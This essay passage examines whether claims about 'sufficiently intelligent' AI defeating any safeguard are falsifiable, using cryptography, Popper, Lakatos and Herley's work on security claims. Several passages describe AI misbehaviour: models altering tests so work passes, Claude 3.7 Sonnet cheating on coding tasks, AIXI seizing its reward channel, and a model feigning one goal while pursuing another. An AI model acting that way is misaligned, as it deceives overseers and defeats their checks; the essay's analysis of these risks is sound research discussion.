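Hashing also keeps a limit assumption, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every possible password until one matched. Nearly all of cryptography is like this. Moni Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), explains that almost every interesting task requires assuming that some computation takes a lot of time or memory, and that cryptographers can't prove these assumptions. (An exception is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that people use only once. Computing power doesn't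 help against it.)

Naor states such assumptions with three numbers. Let N be the product of two randomly chosen primes p and q, each n bits long. The assumption that factoring is hard says that for every attack A that runs for at most time t,

Pr[A(N) = (p, q)] ≤ ε

where ε is a small probability. This covers every method of attack, including those that nobody has thought of, but only up to the time limit t. In the terms of the design rule, the worst-case range has an upper end, and t is the kind of number that threshold claims leave out.

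Because the assumption includes specific numbers, other people can try to refute it. A designer publishes a value of N as a challenge, and if someone finds p and q within the time limit, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. Naor's actual challenge is more elaborate, because an attack that works on one number in a million might refute the assumption but fail on a single published N. A security proof shows that either the system is secure or the assumption is false. Naor thinks such a proof is interesting when it bases a claim that is hard to refute on an assumption that is easy to refute.

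Two of Naor's problem cases resemble threshold claims. In the first, a fictional cryptographer, Alice, bases a signature scheme on the assumption that someone who has seen many valid signatures can't produce a new one. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming the scheme is secure. Defining "sufficiently intelligent" as "intelligent enough to resist" is circular in the same way. The second case is an assumption that for every program that produces certain pairs of numbers, there is some program that also produces the secret exponent behind them. This is one of Watkins's all-and-some statements, and Naor couldn't fit it into any category of falsifiable assumptions, apparently because of the order of its quantifiers.

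The security claim for HAWK was publicly refuted in July 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to verify who sent a message, and NIST, the US standards agency, was evaluating it as a defense against future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). For the smallest test version, this cut the work needed to recover a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack took three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (SC Media, *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, 2026). The designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew HAWK from NIST's process. They might have proposed larger keys instead, much as a claimant raises c, but that would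 have given everyone another definite number to attack.

Cryptographers can also reduce the risk from a limit assumption that they can't remove. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a method, found by an internal version of Claude, for attacking two of NIST's new encryption standards with a quantum computer. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so the standards remain unbroken (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). A panel of cryptographers nevertheless advised organizations to use the highest security level their systems support and to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that breaking one scheme wouldn't be enough. This advice doesn't depend on predicting a break. Combining such schemes is better than hiding seven keys in seven places, because the same attack is less likely to defeat both schemes.

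### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Designers can't state assumptions they haven't noticed. Yudkowsky illustrates this on Arbital with a builder who puts a password-checking program inside a fortress and proves mathematically that it only answers "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer gets the password by timing the answers. The program compares a guess with the password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail.

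The cryptographer can therefore find the letters one by one. A password of 20 lowercase letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, but this method needs at most 520 different guesses, each repeated until the difference in timing shows. The builder's proof was correct but didn't cover timing, because the builder had assumed without noticing that the time taken reveals nothing about the password.

Expert designers make such mistakes too. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for attacks and reviewed their findings. Eight published constructions failed because of flaws in what was built on their underlying assumptions, not in the assumptions themselves. One was a commitment scheme, which is supposed to lock a sender into a single message before it is revealed, but the sender could open it to any message. Similarly, a team could list only true limit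 assumptions for an AI system and still build a wrong argument on them.

### Why password hashing fails the Omni Test

The Omni Test has no time limit t. An all-powerful attacker could reverse any hash, and an all-knowing one would already have the password. Even the one-time pad fails, because it is secure only if the attacker doesn't know the key. By this standard, Coral's solution is a *capability-dependent measure*, meaning it works only while some assumed limit holds. It is a very good one, and it satisfies the version of the design rule that covers a bounded range.

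On Arbital, Yudkowsky distinguishes between security that keeps a little brother out of someone's files, security that keeps out major governments, and security that stops superintelligences from getting what they want. He calls the last unobtainable and adds that people would find it very hard to know if they had it. He doesn't claim that security engineers could do better. If someone asked one for an operating system that would be unhackable for a century with the fate of the world at stake, he thinks the right answer would be "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that."

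That is why he prioritizes making an AI that doesn't want to cause harm over any barrier. He acknowledges that this part of his approach has no strong analogue in computer security. Security engineers can't redesign their attackers, whereas AI developers choose how to build and train the system they are worried about. That difference is a reason to aim for more than cryptographers do, but it also means that cryptography's success is little evidence that an AI could pass the Omni Test.

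### Different reasons to plan for the worst

The cryptographer wants a solution that works in as many situations as possible. People also plan for the worst for other reasons, some of which are forecasts. Shlegeris thinks people often confuse these reasons, and says he had recently done so himself. The table lists the main reasons he gives and, for each, a suitable reply when somebody calls a scenario far-fetched.

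| Reason | Answer to "that's far-fetched" | Is it a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | The action would be strange, but a powerful search is looking for actions like it | Yes, that the search exists and can succeed |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let's discuss the odds | Yes, about how common bad outcomes are |
| You want a general solution | Maybe, but a solution to this case should work in easier ones | No |
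| You want to work where you can make the most difference | Maybe, but effort matters most in cases like this | No, but it depends on one |
| Many unlikely things could go wrong | This one probably won't happen, but it is worth preventing them all | Not about any one of them, but about the total |

Shlegeris includes a suggestion from Mary Phuong to separate the question of when to expect things to go badly because they really will from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do, whatever their probability. Being optimized against and facing mostly bad possibilities are reasons to expect things to go badly. Wanting a general solution or the most impact is a reason to concentrate on the bad cases. Wanting to prevent many small risks is another, but only if the risks add up. For example, a hundred independent risks of 1 percent each give a 63 percent chance that at least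 one happens.

The two reasons for belief call for different precautions. If an AI is looking for a harmful action that ten human reviewers will miss, blocking most of the ways to fool them achieves little, because the AI can use one that is left. If training instead lands at random on one of many possible models, half of them safe, the chance of a safe model is 50 percent, and removing some of the dangerous ones raises it. Shlegeris had been treating the second situation like the first.

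The argument about impact can favor optimism as well as pessimism. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success p follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment research progresses. A little progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so the same work raises p about 25 times as much in the middle. Someone who expects success should therefore work on cases that are worse than expected, and someone who expects failure should work on cases that are better.

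Only the search for a general solution involves no estimate of how likely the worst case is. It does require that the hard case be solvable and that its solution carry over to easier cases, which isn't guaranteed. For example, Garrabrant's predictor is safe at high capability and dangerous below it. A designer searching for a general solution can still, without predicting anything, use the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent would get around any barrier. A designer who adds that the AI *will* look for a way around is making a forecast.

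### Whether training has an attacker

Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), argues that training an AI to have good values isn't like computer security, because usually nobody is trying to defeat the training. A security defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, since attackers adapt to it. But a training technique that produces acceptable values 99 percent of the time keeps that success rate, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to improve its score, doesn't adapt to defeat the technique.

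Pope agrees that there are attackers outside training. Users try to trick released chatbots into breaking their rules, and a misaligned AI would be an adversary. But he doesn't think training is adversarial just because it could produce an adversary. Both he and Yudkowsky want methods that avoid creating hostile AIs, though Yudkowsky thinks this is much harder than Pope does.

Yudkowsky had already answered part of this objection in the 2017 dialogue for MIRI, where Coral says that optimization matters more than the adversary. She imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. About 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs are possible, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one of these before the end of the universe. A process that selects for misbehavior might find one, and that process need not be a person with bad intentions.

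Who is right depends on what training selects for. Suppose a developer rewards a model for making software pass its tests. If the model can alter the tests, doing so earns the same score as fixing the software, so training can reinforce it without anyone intending harm, as Coral's argument implies. But if a few possible models have a harmful goal that never affects their scores, training doesn't make those models more likely, and Pope's 99 percent doesn't change. A harder case is a model that acquires a goal partway through training and then behaves well to protect it. That model would be an adversary inside the training process. Pope thought this very unlikely, partly because such a model would have few ways to influence its own training.

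A commenter replied to Pope that training is neutral but the AI it produces may be "thinking back", so developers need the security mindset when they choose the training data and the scoring. Pope agreed that the mindset suits an AI that is already misaligned. The commenter thought they still disagreed about how many of the possible choices lead to an aligned AI. Shlegeris's question of whether most of the possibilities are bad is the same one, and answering it requires a forecast.

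### A good maximizer or a hostile one

Christiano made a related distinction in comments on Arbital. He found it reasonable to assume, as a precaution, that an AI built to maximize X might do so very well, leaving its developers unhappy with what the maximum of X turns out to be. He found it "considerably more speculative" to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence, which would pursue a goal other than the one developers optimized for.

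An example of the first problem is AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that a drive to compress sensory data better would lead an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky points out that the AI would satisfy this drive better by creating subagents that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Each string looks random until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing. Anyone can check this reasoning from the definition of the goal. A designer who avoids the goal for this reason is following the design rule without predicting how capable any AI will be.

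Christiano accepted that the second problem is real, and thought most serious people would too. He doubted that it resembles defending against an attacker. Yudkowsky replied that most obvious training methods produce a system with a different goal by default. His main example was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people with no explicit drive to do so. He connected the problem to cryptography because an advanced system pursuing Y might deliberately pretend to pursue X. Fixing every known difference between X and Y would then be weak evidence that none remained, just as fixing the known holes in a program doesn't show that attackers can't break it.

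That comparison is sound if the system can pretend and has a reason to, but Christiano called that assumption speculative. Evolution is also only one example, and Pope argues it is a poor one because evolution shaped how humans learn, whereas developers train the finished system directly.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim more strongly in their 2025 book. They forecast that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how people train it. Barnett and colleagues therefore ask for empirical evidence about existing training methods.

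## Whether turning a claim into a rule removes the need for evidence

Barnett and colleagues want evidence for a forecast, and a defender of the design rule can answer that an instruction doesn't need any. Written out as an argument, the answer has four steps:

1. Defenders use the threshold claim as a rule for designers.
2. Rules are neither true nor false.
3. Only something true or false can be at fault for being unfalsifiable.
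4. Therefore the charge of unfalsifiability fails.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a fault in one of them.

Some writers do use the claim as a rule. The Omni Test supposes an omnipotent AI, which nobody predicts. But the claim alone doesn't determine which rule to adopt. Even if a sufficiently intelligent agent would find a way around any barrier, a designer who believed this might stop relying on barriers, keep the AI too weak to get around them, or refuse to build it. Popper made a similar point about physics. The principle that no signal travels faster than light implies that physicists won't find one, but it doesn't forbid them to look.

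People can also follow a rule while rejecting the claim that goes with it. Watkins made this point in a 1958 paper on metaphysical doctrines that guide research. He wrote that a person may reject such a doctrine "in its fact-stating form while subscribing to the prescriptive version of it" (quoted in Imre Lakatos, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, 1968). So a programmer who thinks superintelligence is impossible can, without contradiction, refuse to let safety depend on an AI's weakness. But the programmer still needs a reason to follow the rule, and the rejected claim can't be that reason.

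Rules are neither true nor false. The philosopher Codell Carter makes this point about Lakatos's rules for research, which can look like very general claims about the world when written down. Carter adds that people can still show that a rule is useful for some objective, such as explaining or controlling nature. Whether it is useful is a question of fact.

Popper compared the rules of scientific method to the rules of chess. Nobody asks for evidence that bishops should move diagonally, because moving them that way is part of playing chess. The four-step argument would be strong if the design rule were like this, but people follow the design rule to avoid a catastrophe, and the catastrophe could still happen to a team that followed the rule exactly.

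The weakest premise is that only true-or-false statements can be at fault. Popper's supreme rule for science is that its other rules must not protect any statement against falsification. The instruction "never count an obedient AI as evidence about a more intelligent one" can't be falsified, since it is neither true nor false, but it breaks Popper's rule because it shields threshold claims from every counterexample. The design rule doesn't have this fault if whoever adopts it gives up the threshold claim, because then it has no statement to shield.

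A simpler problem with that premise is that, as Norton argues, what is usually wrong with an unfalsifiable claim is its lack of evidence. Norton gives the example of creation science, which nobody could meaningfully test, according to a 1999 statement by the US National Academy of Sciences. Supporters of creation science responded with a test, challenging biologists to describe a realistic evolutionary path to the rotating motor that drives some bacteria. The Academy described one in 2008. Creation science was therefore testable, and its defect was that the evidence didn't support it. Critics of threshold claims can likewise restate their complaint as "you haven't given us enough reason to act on this," which applies to instructions as much as to claims.

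### Popper's rule about causes

The closest precedent for the reply is in Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934). Popper holds that explaining an event causally means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For example, if a thread can hold only one pound and someone hangs two pounds on it, we can deduce that the thread will break. The principle of causality is the claim that any event can be explained this way.

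Popper thought the word "can" was ambiguous. If it means only that somebody could always make up laws and facts from which the event follows, the principle is true but empty. If it means that strict laws govern the world, the principle has content, but no observation could falsify it, because a scientist who fails to find the law behind some event may not have looked hard enough.

Karl Popper excluded the principle of causality from science as metaphysical, without adopting or rejecting it. In its place he proposed a rule that scientists should never give up the search for universal laws or stop trying to explain events causally. In his view, people who believe in causality have turned this sensible rule into a supposed fact about the universe. A defender of claims about "sufficiently intelligent" AI can similarly argue that they began as a sensible rule, not to rely on an AI's limits, which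 people later started to state as a prediction.

Popper thought that a rule still needs justification. He suggested comparing a set of rules that includes a principle with a set that omits it, and asking whether the principle leads to contradictions, whether it helps and whether we need it. He rejected the principle of induction, which is supposed to justify inferring general laws from observed cases, because he thought it failed all three tests. He defended his own criterion of falsifiability by arguing that it was fruitful.

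Popper also considered whether his rule about causes might be pointless. The physicist Werner Heisenberg and others took quantum mechanics to show that exact predictions about single particles were impossible. Popper answered that if this was an empirical claim, scientists ought to try to falsify it by continuing to look for laws that would allow such predictions. He later conceded that part of this argument was misleading as it stood. His rule is unusually easy to defend because following it is how people will discover any such laws that exist, and if there are none, they will only have wasted some effort.

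Following Popper's rule can produce evidence that the rule was worth following, but following the design rule mostly doesn't. If a team removes every limit assumption from its safety argument and the system runs safely for ten years, the team still doesn't know whether the assumptions were true. Defenders of the design rule therefore need evidence from elsewhere.

### Judging a rule by what it produces

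*Confirmable and influential Metaphysics* (Banno, 2020) lists determinism and the conservation laws among Watkins's examples of metaphysical doctrines. Watkins thought people could criticize and weigh such doctrines even though they couldn't prove or refute them, but he offered no single test for doing so. He wrote that the task was more like "assessing the worth of a man's character than the legality of his acts". A philosophy enthusiast called fdrake, who quoted this in an online discussion, thought it was a cop-out and asked how anyone was supposed to weigh the doctrines.

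The comparison with character suggests an answer, which is to look at a long record. In the same discussion, Banno gave the example of a marble that rolls into a row of marbles, after which they all stop dead. A physicist could say that the momentum had gone somewhere unspecified in the universe, and nobody could refute this. But people would be less inclined to believe in the conservation of momentum afterward, and presumably much less so after the tenth such excuse.

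Lakatos had a more definite test. He described a research programme as a set of rules about which paths to avoid and which to pursue. Researchers decide to treat a hard core of claims as irrefutable, and when a prediction fails they change something else. He imagined a planet that strays slightly from the orbit Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. If no telescope finds that planet, the Newtonian says a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. If a satellite then finds no dust, the Newtonian says the satellite's instruments were at fault.

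Lakatos thought this could be excellent science, even though it looks just like raising the threshold c whenever an AI system turns out to be docile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives his two conditions: each new version of the theory must predict new and unexpected facts, and some of those predictions must come true. The Newtonian says where to point the telescope and then where to send the satellite, but someone who says only "that AI wasn't intelligent enough" makes no new prediction to check.

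The encyclopedia also quotes an earlier attempt to save a theory by treating it as a method. The Marxist philosopher György Lukács wrote that even if science proved all of Marx's assertions false, people could accept this and remain Marxists as long as they "adhered to the Marxist method". Lakatos, a committed Stalinist in his youth, came to see this indifference to facts as unscientific, and he considered a method bad if its predictions kept failing.

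His most encouraging example for defenders of the design rule is the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights weren't, and Prout said this was because the samples were impure. His followers set out to purify them, and in the process they overturned one theory of chemical purification after another. Lakatos thought this work would have been worth doing even if Prout's idea had been completely baseless. (It wasn't. Chemists had wrongly assumed that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements, and after 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school gave up that assumption.)

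By analogy, the design rule could be worth following even if no AI ever reaches the threshold, as long as it leads to useful designs. Arbital credits the rule with helping to motivate research on corrigibility, which aims to build AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. Arbital also illustrates the rule with conservative planning, in which an AI takes only the kinds of action people have approved. The rule's record is modest so far, since Arbital treats the off-switch as an unsolved problem.

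Lakatos wanted people to treat young research programmes leniently. He pointed out that scientists took about a century to accept Newton's claim that Kepler's ellipses were crucial evidence for his theory over Descartes's. Engineers who have to choose a design this year can't wait that long to decide whether a rule is a good one.

### Dragon-proof cities

The main objection to the four-step argument is that "do Y to get X" is good advice only if Y helps bring about X, which is a factual claim that needs evidence. Any prediction can also be reworded as an instruction, so if rewording removed the need for evidence, no prediction would need evidence.

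Suppose a prophet tells a city council that a dragon will burn the city down, but has no evidence. The next day the prophet returns with a rule: "Do not let the safety of the city depend on there being no dragons." The prophet says that this isn't a prediction and that the council shouldn't have to guess whether dragons exist. The council still has grounds to object, because following the rule would mean paying for stone roofs and deep shelters. The four-step argument implies that the council has no such grounds, because the rule is neither true nor false.

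Then a rival prophet arrives who believes that dragons attack only cities that prepare for them, and whose rule is "never build defenses against dragons." The two rules are equally hard to falsify, and the council can't follow both. Threshold claims about AI also lead to conflicting rules. If a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that it ought to accept shutdown, then designers should make their systems as intelligent as possible as fast as possible. Stating a claim as an instruction doesn't help designers choose between that advice and the worst-case design rule.

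It helps to consider the measures one at a time. Stone roofs are a good idea because a kitchen spark can set thatch on fire just as a dragon's breath would, and the council can find out how often kitchens burn. Imagining a dragon is useful here for finding fire hazards. Giant crossbows are a waste of money unless there are dragons. Whether to build the shelters depends on whether the city has other enemies. In each case the council decides by looking at facts about fires, enemies and dragons.

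The design rule for AI is much better supported than the rule about dragons, but its support also comes from facts. Many companies are trying to make AI systems more capable and keep succeeding, whereas nobody is breeding dragons.

Christiano made a version of this objection in his comments on Arbital, writing that the value of designing for large differences in power between AI systems "seems to depend on an empirical claim" about how plausible such differences are. He wasn't persuaded by the answer that nobody can be sure the difference is small, at least when people can say fairly precisely how small it has to be. Yudkowsky replied that a system that becomes unsafe when one part outgrows another is badly designed, and asked what would make it safe in that situation. But as another commenter pointed out, Christiano had said the situation was unlikely, not that it would be safe. He could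 agree that it would be dangerous and still want evidence about whether it would happen.

### Four facts the design rule depends on

The factual claims behind the design rule are these:

- (a) Designers can't reliably put a limit on what the system will be able to do.
- (b) A failure in an extreme case reveals a flaw that matters in other cases too.
- (c) Designers can afford to remove the limit assumption.
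- (d) Nobody can undo the failure once it has happened.

Either (a) or (b) is enough to give designers a reason to care about an extreme case. In the story about the planets, the reason is (b) alone, and with AI it could be (a) alone. If both are false, the failure will never happen and designers can't learn about anything else from it, so the rule has no purpose. Designers need (c) in any case, and (d) affects how much they should be willing to give up to follow the rule.

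In the dragon rule, (a) is false because cities can safely assume that there are no dragons. The stone roofs are still justified because (b) is true of them, but the crossbows are not justified because neither condition holds for them.

So the reply still needs evidence, but for four claims about designers, flaws, drawbacks and accidents instead of one claim about superintelligent agents. This is an improvement because people can start investigating all four before anyone builds a superintelligence. For instance, they can check how well past estimates of AI's limits have held up, or what designers lose by not relying on such estimates.

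However, the four claims also contain vague words. If a team's estimate of an AI's limits holds for ten years, a defender can say that the team was lucky and the estimate wasn't "reliable", just as one can say that a docile system wasn't "sufficiently" intelligent. The remedy in both cases is to make a claim that could be checked against the record, such as "Most published limits on what AI can do fail within five years".

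### What software bugs show about extreme failures

The claim that an extreme failure reveals a general flaw comes from software, which is also the best place to test it. Arbital recommends fixing every exotic failure because an exotic failure "always means the underlying design is broken". A single exotic failure with a purely local cause would refute this. For example, a programmer might mistype one number in a table that the program reads only when seven planets line up. The weaker claim that such failures often have wider causes is more plausible, and it may be enough to justify the rule.

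In support, Arbital quotes a story about companies that didn't want customers to answer automatic messages, so they sent them from a made-up address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive all the replies, including bounced messages with bank account statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies must have thought the replies were harmless. They could have avoided the trouble by working out what the replies might contain, which takes some cleverness, or just by having a policy of not tolerating odd behavior even when it looks harmless.

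People repeat this story because it turned out badly. Nobody writes about odd behavior that stayed harmless, so the story doesn't show how often such behavior matters. The story also depends on somebody registering the domain. A flaw can be dangerous because an attacker may combine it with others, or because it shows that the programmers misunderstood their own program, and only the second would worry NASA.

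OpenBSD, a free operating system designed for security, is a more systematic example. According to Arbital, its developers treat any bug that causes a crash as a security flaw, however unusual the circumstances, because the crash shows that the code doesn't stay within its bounds. The OpenBSD project says its policy is to fix bugs even when nobody has proved that an attacker could exploit them.

OpenBSD's reason, unlike Arbital's, is to save auditors' time. Its *Code Audited for Errors* says on one slide that deciding whether a bug is exploitable isn't worth it, and that fixing the error and moving on is more useful. Suppose fixing a bug takes an hour and finding out whether it is exploitable takes eight. An auditor with 100 bugs can fix them all in 100 hours, or spend 800 hours deciding which ones to fix. Fixing everything is better even if only one of the bugs is dangerous. OpenBSD's policy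 is therefore stronger evidence that some assumptions take little work to remove than that extreme failures reveal general flaws.

OpenBSD's developers don't put all serious bugs in one category, either. They label each patch as a security, reliability or interoperability fix, as *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* notes in its review of two years of published patches. Two of the reliability fixes listed in OpenBSD (2025) differ in how far the cause extended. In June 2025 the developers changed a program that fetches website certificates so that it would try again, instead of giving up, if a certificate was in a state called "processing". Nobody had yet observed that state. This is about as close as real software comes to a crash that needs a rare combination of conditions, and the cause seems local, since one program lacked instructions for one situation. A month earlier they had replaced some incorrect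 time zone files because the program that generates them was broken. Correcting a single file by hand would have missed that problem.

OpenBSD reports that its auditors found thousands of errors and usually fixed a bug months or years before it was found elsewhere, so most security advisories didn't affect the system. Some of the errors they fixed without studying them must therefore have been dangerous. But the developers decline to work out which bugs are exploitable, so they can't say what share were, and without that figure they can't show how much the policy achieves.

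It hasn't kept out simple mistakes either, according to *Development practises*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re, a website critical of the project. Its examples include two fixes from August 2016 for integer overflows, which happen when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. The page also quotes the security researcher Saar Amar, who recommends eliminating whole classes of bugs rather than blocking particular exploits. Anyone who believes that extreme failures reveal general flaws should agree, because adding "if the planets line up, don't crash" would prevent the crash without fixing the flaw.

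Even a good estimate of how many crashes are exploitable would not test (b) directly. A mistyped number might give an attacker control of a computer without having any connection to the rest of the program, while attackers might have no use for a programmer's deep misunderstanding that causes trouble throughout the code. To test (b), researchers would have to collect failures that occur only under absurd conditions, trace their causes, and count how many of those causes also lead to failures in ordinary use.

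The proportion wouldn't need to be high. Let q be the chance that the cause of an extreme failure will also do harm in ordinary use, H the cost of that harm and K the cost of the fix. On average, the fix pays for itself if

qH > K

For a space probe worth $100 million, a fix that costs $1,000 is worth making if q is more than 1 in 100,000. For a word processor where the likely harm is $10,000, q has to be more than 1 in 10. This fits Yudkowsky's view that the makers of a word processor can wait for complaints. But q is a probability, and the design rule was supposed to work without any. A defender who justifies the rule this way is relying on an estimate, though it concerns flaws in a design and not how powerful AI will become.

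It is harder to say whether the idea carries over from software bugs to an AI's goals. An ordinary person who suddenly became omnipotent might well cause a disaster with one careless wish, but this wouldn't show that the person was a dangerous neighbor. Arbital argues that an AI that fails the Omni Test prefers some outcome to everything people would find acceptable, and that it may look for ways to bring that outcome about. Researchers could test part of this by giving AI systems unusual powers in a simulation and checking whether the ones that do harm there also misbehave more in everyday tasks. If there were no connection, (b) would lose much of its support in the case of AI.

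In at least one case, an impossible extreme did reveal a flaw that ordinary systems can share. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes a number arriving through a reward channel, though no computer could run it. Hutter imagined AIXI's creators controlling the number to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get higher rewards by seizing the channel from them. The flaw is that the design rewards a signal instead of the work the signal is supposed to measure, and an agent doesn't have to be superintelligent to exploit that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, plausibly has the same cause. Hay's analysis came years before the cheating, so it is better evidence than the story about email, but it is only one case.

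## Why a claim that a safeguard is necessary cannot be refuted

Instead of waiting for research on how often extreme failures reveal general flaws, a defender of the design rule could say that the rule is necessary because designers who follow anything weaker won't be safe. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that no observation could refute the claim that a given safeguard is necessary. Most of his examples involve passwords, but the argument applies to anything people use to prevent harm.

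### The proof

The password on a bank account is an example of a system that protects something. Let Y be the set of such systems that will avoid bad outcomes. Herley assumes only that people recognize a bad outcome when it happens, and doesn't define the term.

We can observe that a system is outside Y when it fails, but we can never observe that it is in Y, because a system that has worked so far may fail tomorrow. Herley says he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. His experience doesn't show that the password is in Y or refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

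Now let X be the set of systems that have a certain safeguard. The safeguard is *sufficient* if it guarantees safety, and *necessary* if no system is safe without it:

sufficient: every system in X is in Y

necessary: every system in Y is in X

One breach of a system that has a safeguard refutes the claim that the safeguard is sufficient for security. To refute the claim that the safeguard is necessary, someone would have to find a secure system that lacks it. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim.

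Watkins's work on all-and-some statements leads to the same result. The necessity claim is that for every system without the safeguard, there is some time at which it fails, so in general nobody can verify it either. The sufficiency claim can be tested because it has no "there is some" in it: a system with the safeguard fails at no time. Adding a deadline would make the necessity claim testable too. For example, "attackers will guess every six-character password within ten years" is false if Herley is right about his own password.

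If a system without a safeguard fails, the failure is consistent with both "the safeguard is sufficient" and "the safeguard is necessary". Someone with good evidence that a safeguard works may therefore start to call it necessary, and no later observation will reveal the mistake.

The proof has a gap, because some systems go out of use without ever failing. Suppose a customer closes a bank account after twenty years and nobody ever guessed its short password. This case refutes the claim that every short password *will* fail its owner. A defender would probably answer that the customer was lucky and that an attacker *could* have guessed the password.

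### From "will fail" to "can fail"

That answer replaces a claim about what will happen with a claim about what can happen. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, whom Herley quotes, wrote that a secure system has to defend against all possible attacks, even those its defenders don't know about. Herley reads this as a definition of "secure", since nobody could test it as a claim. A system that meets the definition will avoid bad outcomes, because it makes them impossible. But observing that a bad outcome is impossible is no easier than observing that it will never happen.

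The matching argument for a safeguard is "without X, a bad outcome can happen". Herley calls this a tautology, because it means only that whatever X doesn't make impossible is possible. Herley and van Oorschot write in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that this kind of reasoning can justify anything from strong passwords to Faraday cages. Some writers add that attackers will do anything they are able to do, which is a forecast rather than a tautology.

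Yudkowsky's remark that code is wrong if it hurts people at some speeds of improvement is best read as a definition of "wrong". It may be a good standard for programmers, but they can't infer from it how often code that is wrong in this sense will hurt anyone.

Designers could also define safety as meeting a list of goals, with the advantage that they can check a design against the list. If "safe" means "passes the Omni Test", then passing it is necessary for safety by definition, but the claim that passing it keeps people from harm is a separate one.

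Herley argues that a mathematical proof can't establish necessity either, because a proof can't conclude more than its assumptions contain. Security proofs assume that attackers can't do some things, such as factor a large number in time, and can do others, such as steal the file of hashed passwords. One successful attack refutes an assumption about what attackers can't do. Nothing refutes an assumption about what they can do, since attackers who haven't stolen the file may still be able to. Proofs that a measure is necessary need this second kind of assumption, while proofs that it is sufficient need the first.

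A designer who follows the design rule stops relying on an assumption about an AI's limits, which evidence could refute, and plans for an ability described in a threshold claim, which evidence can't rule out. This can still be sensible because the two possible mistakes do different damage. People find out that a limit assumption is wrong when the system causes harm, whereas designers who plan for an impossible ability waste some effort and never find out. Many people would rather risk that waste when the harm might be an irreversible catastrophe.

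### Sufficiently motivated attackers

Herley writes the usual justification for a safeguard as "if these conditions hold and you don't do X, then this will follow". The conditions, such as his "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", can make the claim untestable even if the consequence is precise. If a system without the safeguard survives a serious attack, its critics can say that the attackers weren't motivated enough, just as someone can say that a docile AI isn't intelligent enough.

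The phrase also lets people ignore evidence that a measure does nothing. When Bruce Schneier wrote about the paper on his blog, Herley commented that it is hard to make progress if the claim "given a sufficiently motivated attacker X is necessary" outweighs the lack of any improvement from X.

Many organizations avoid claiming that their advice is necessary by giving it a weaker label. Herley found that a US government cybersecurity team called its password recommendations "tips" and that a nonprofit security project called its recommendations "best practices". In his view, "it is suggested that you do X" makes no claim, so it can't be refuted, but it also gives no reason to do X. The prophet who turned a prediction about dragons into a rule for the city council had the same problem.

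### Safe at every level, or safe up to level 8

The strictest defense of the design rule is that a design must be safe at every capability level to be safe at all. To refute this, someone would have to show that a design that relies on the AI's limits for safety will never cause serious harm. An AI with an operator and a pause button might run harmlessly for thirty years, but a defender could still say that it had been lucky and might yet cause harm.

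"This design is safe at every level up to 8" is a sufficiency claim, and one serious accident at level 8 or below would refute it. But the developer has to say in advance how to measure the level. Otherwise they could explain away an accident by saying the system must have reached level 9.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| This design is safe at every level up to 8 | Serious harm from the design at level 8 or below |
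| This design is safe at every level | Serious harm from the design at any level |
| No design is safe unless it is safe at every level | Nothing |
| No design is safe unless it is safe up to level 8 | Nothing |
| Every design that relies on a pause button will do serious harm within ten years of its release | One such design that does none in ten years |

A necessity claim is irrefutable because it has no deadline, not because it is strict. A developer who says that a particular design is safe at *every* level takes a bigger risk of being wrong than one who claims safety only up to level 8. Naming a level doesn't make a necessity claim refutable either, because a claim such as "No design is safe unless it is safe up to level 8" still has no deadline.

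In most fields, someone who says a measure is needed has to provide evidence, and until then others may assume it makes no difference. Herley thinks unfalsifiable claims reverse this burden of proof. If people accept that a safeguard is necessary until somebody shows otherwise, they will accept it forever, because nobody can refute the claim.

Defenders of the design rule can reasonably answer that whoever wants to run a dangerous system should bear the burden of proof. Herley's result is compatible with this. A developer who says that a design is safe up to level 8 must support that claim, and a critic can attack it by describing how the design would fail. Yudkowsky does this when he objects that an operator who needs ten minutes can't stop a dangerous gain that takes five. But a critic who rejects the design only because it isn't safe at every level is claiming that such safety is necessary,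 and must support that claim.

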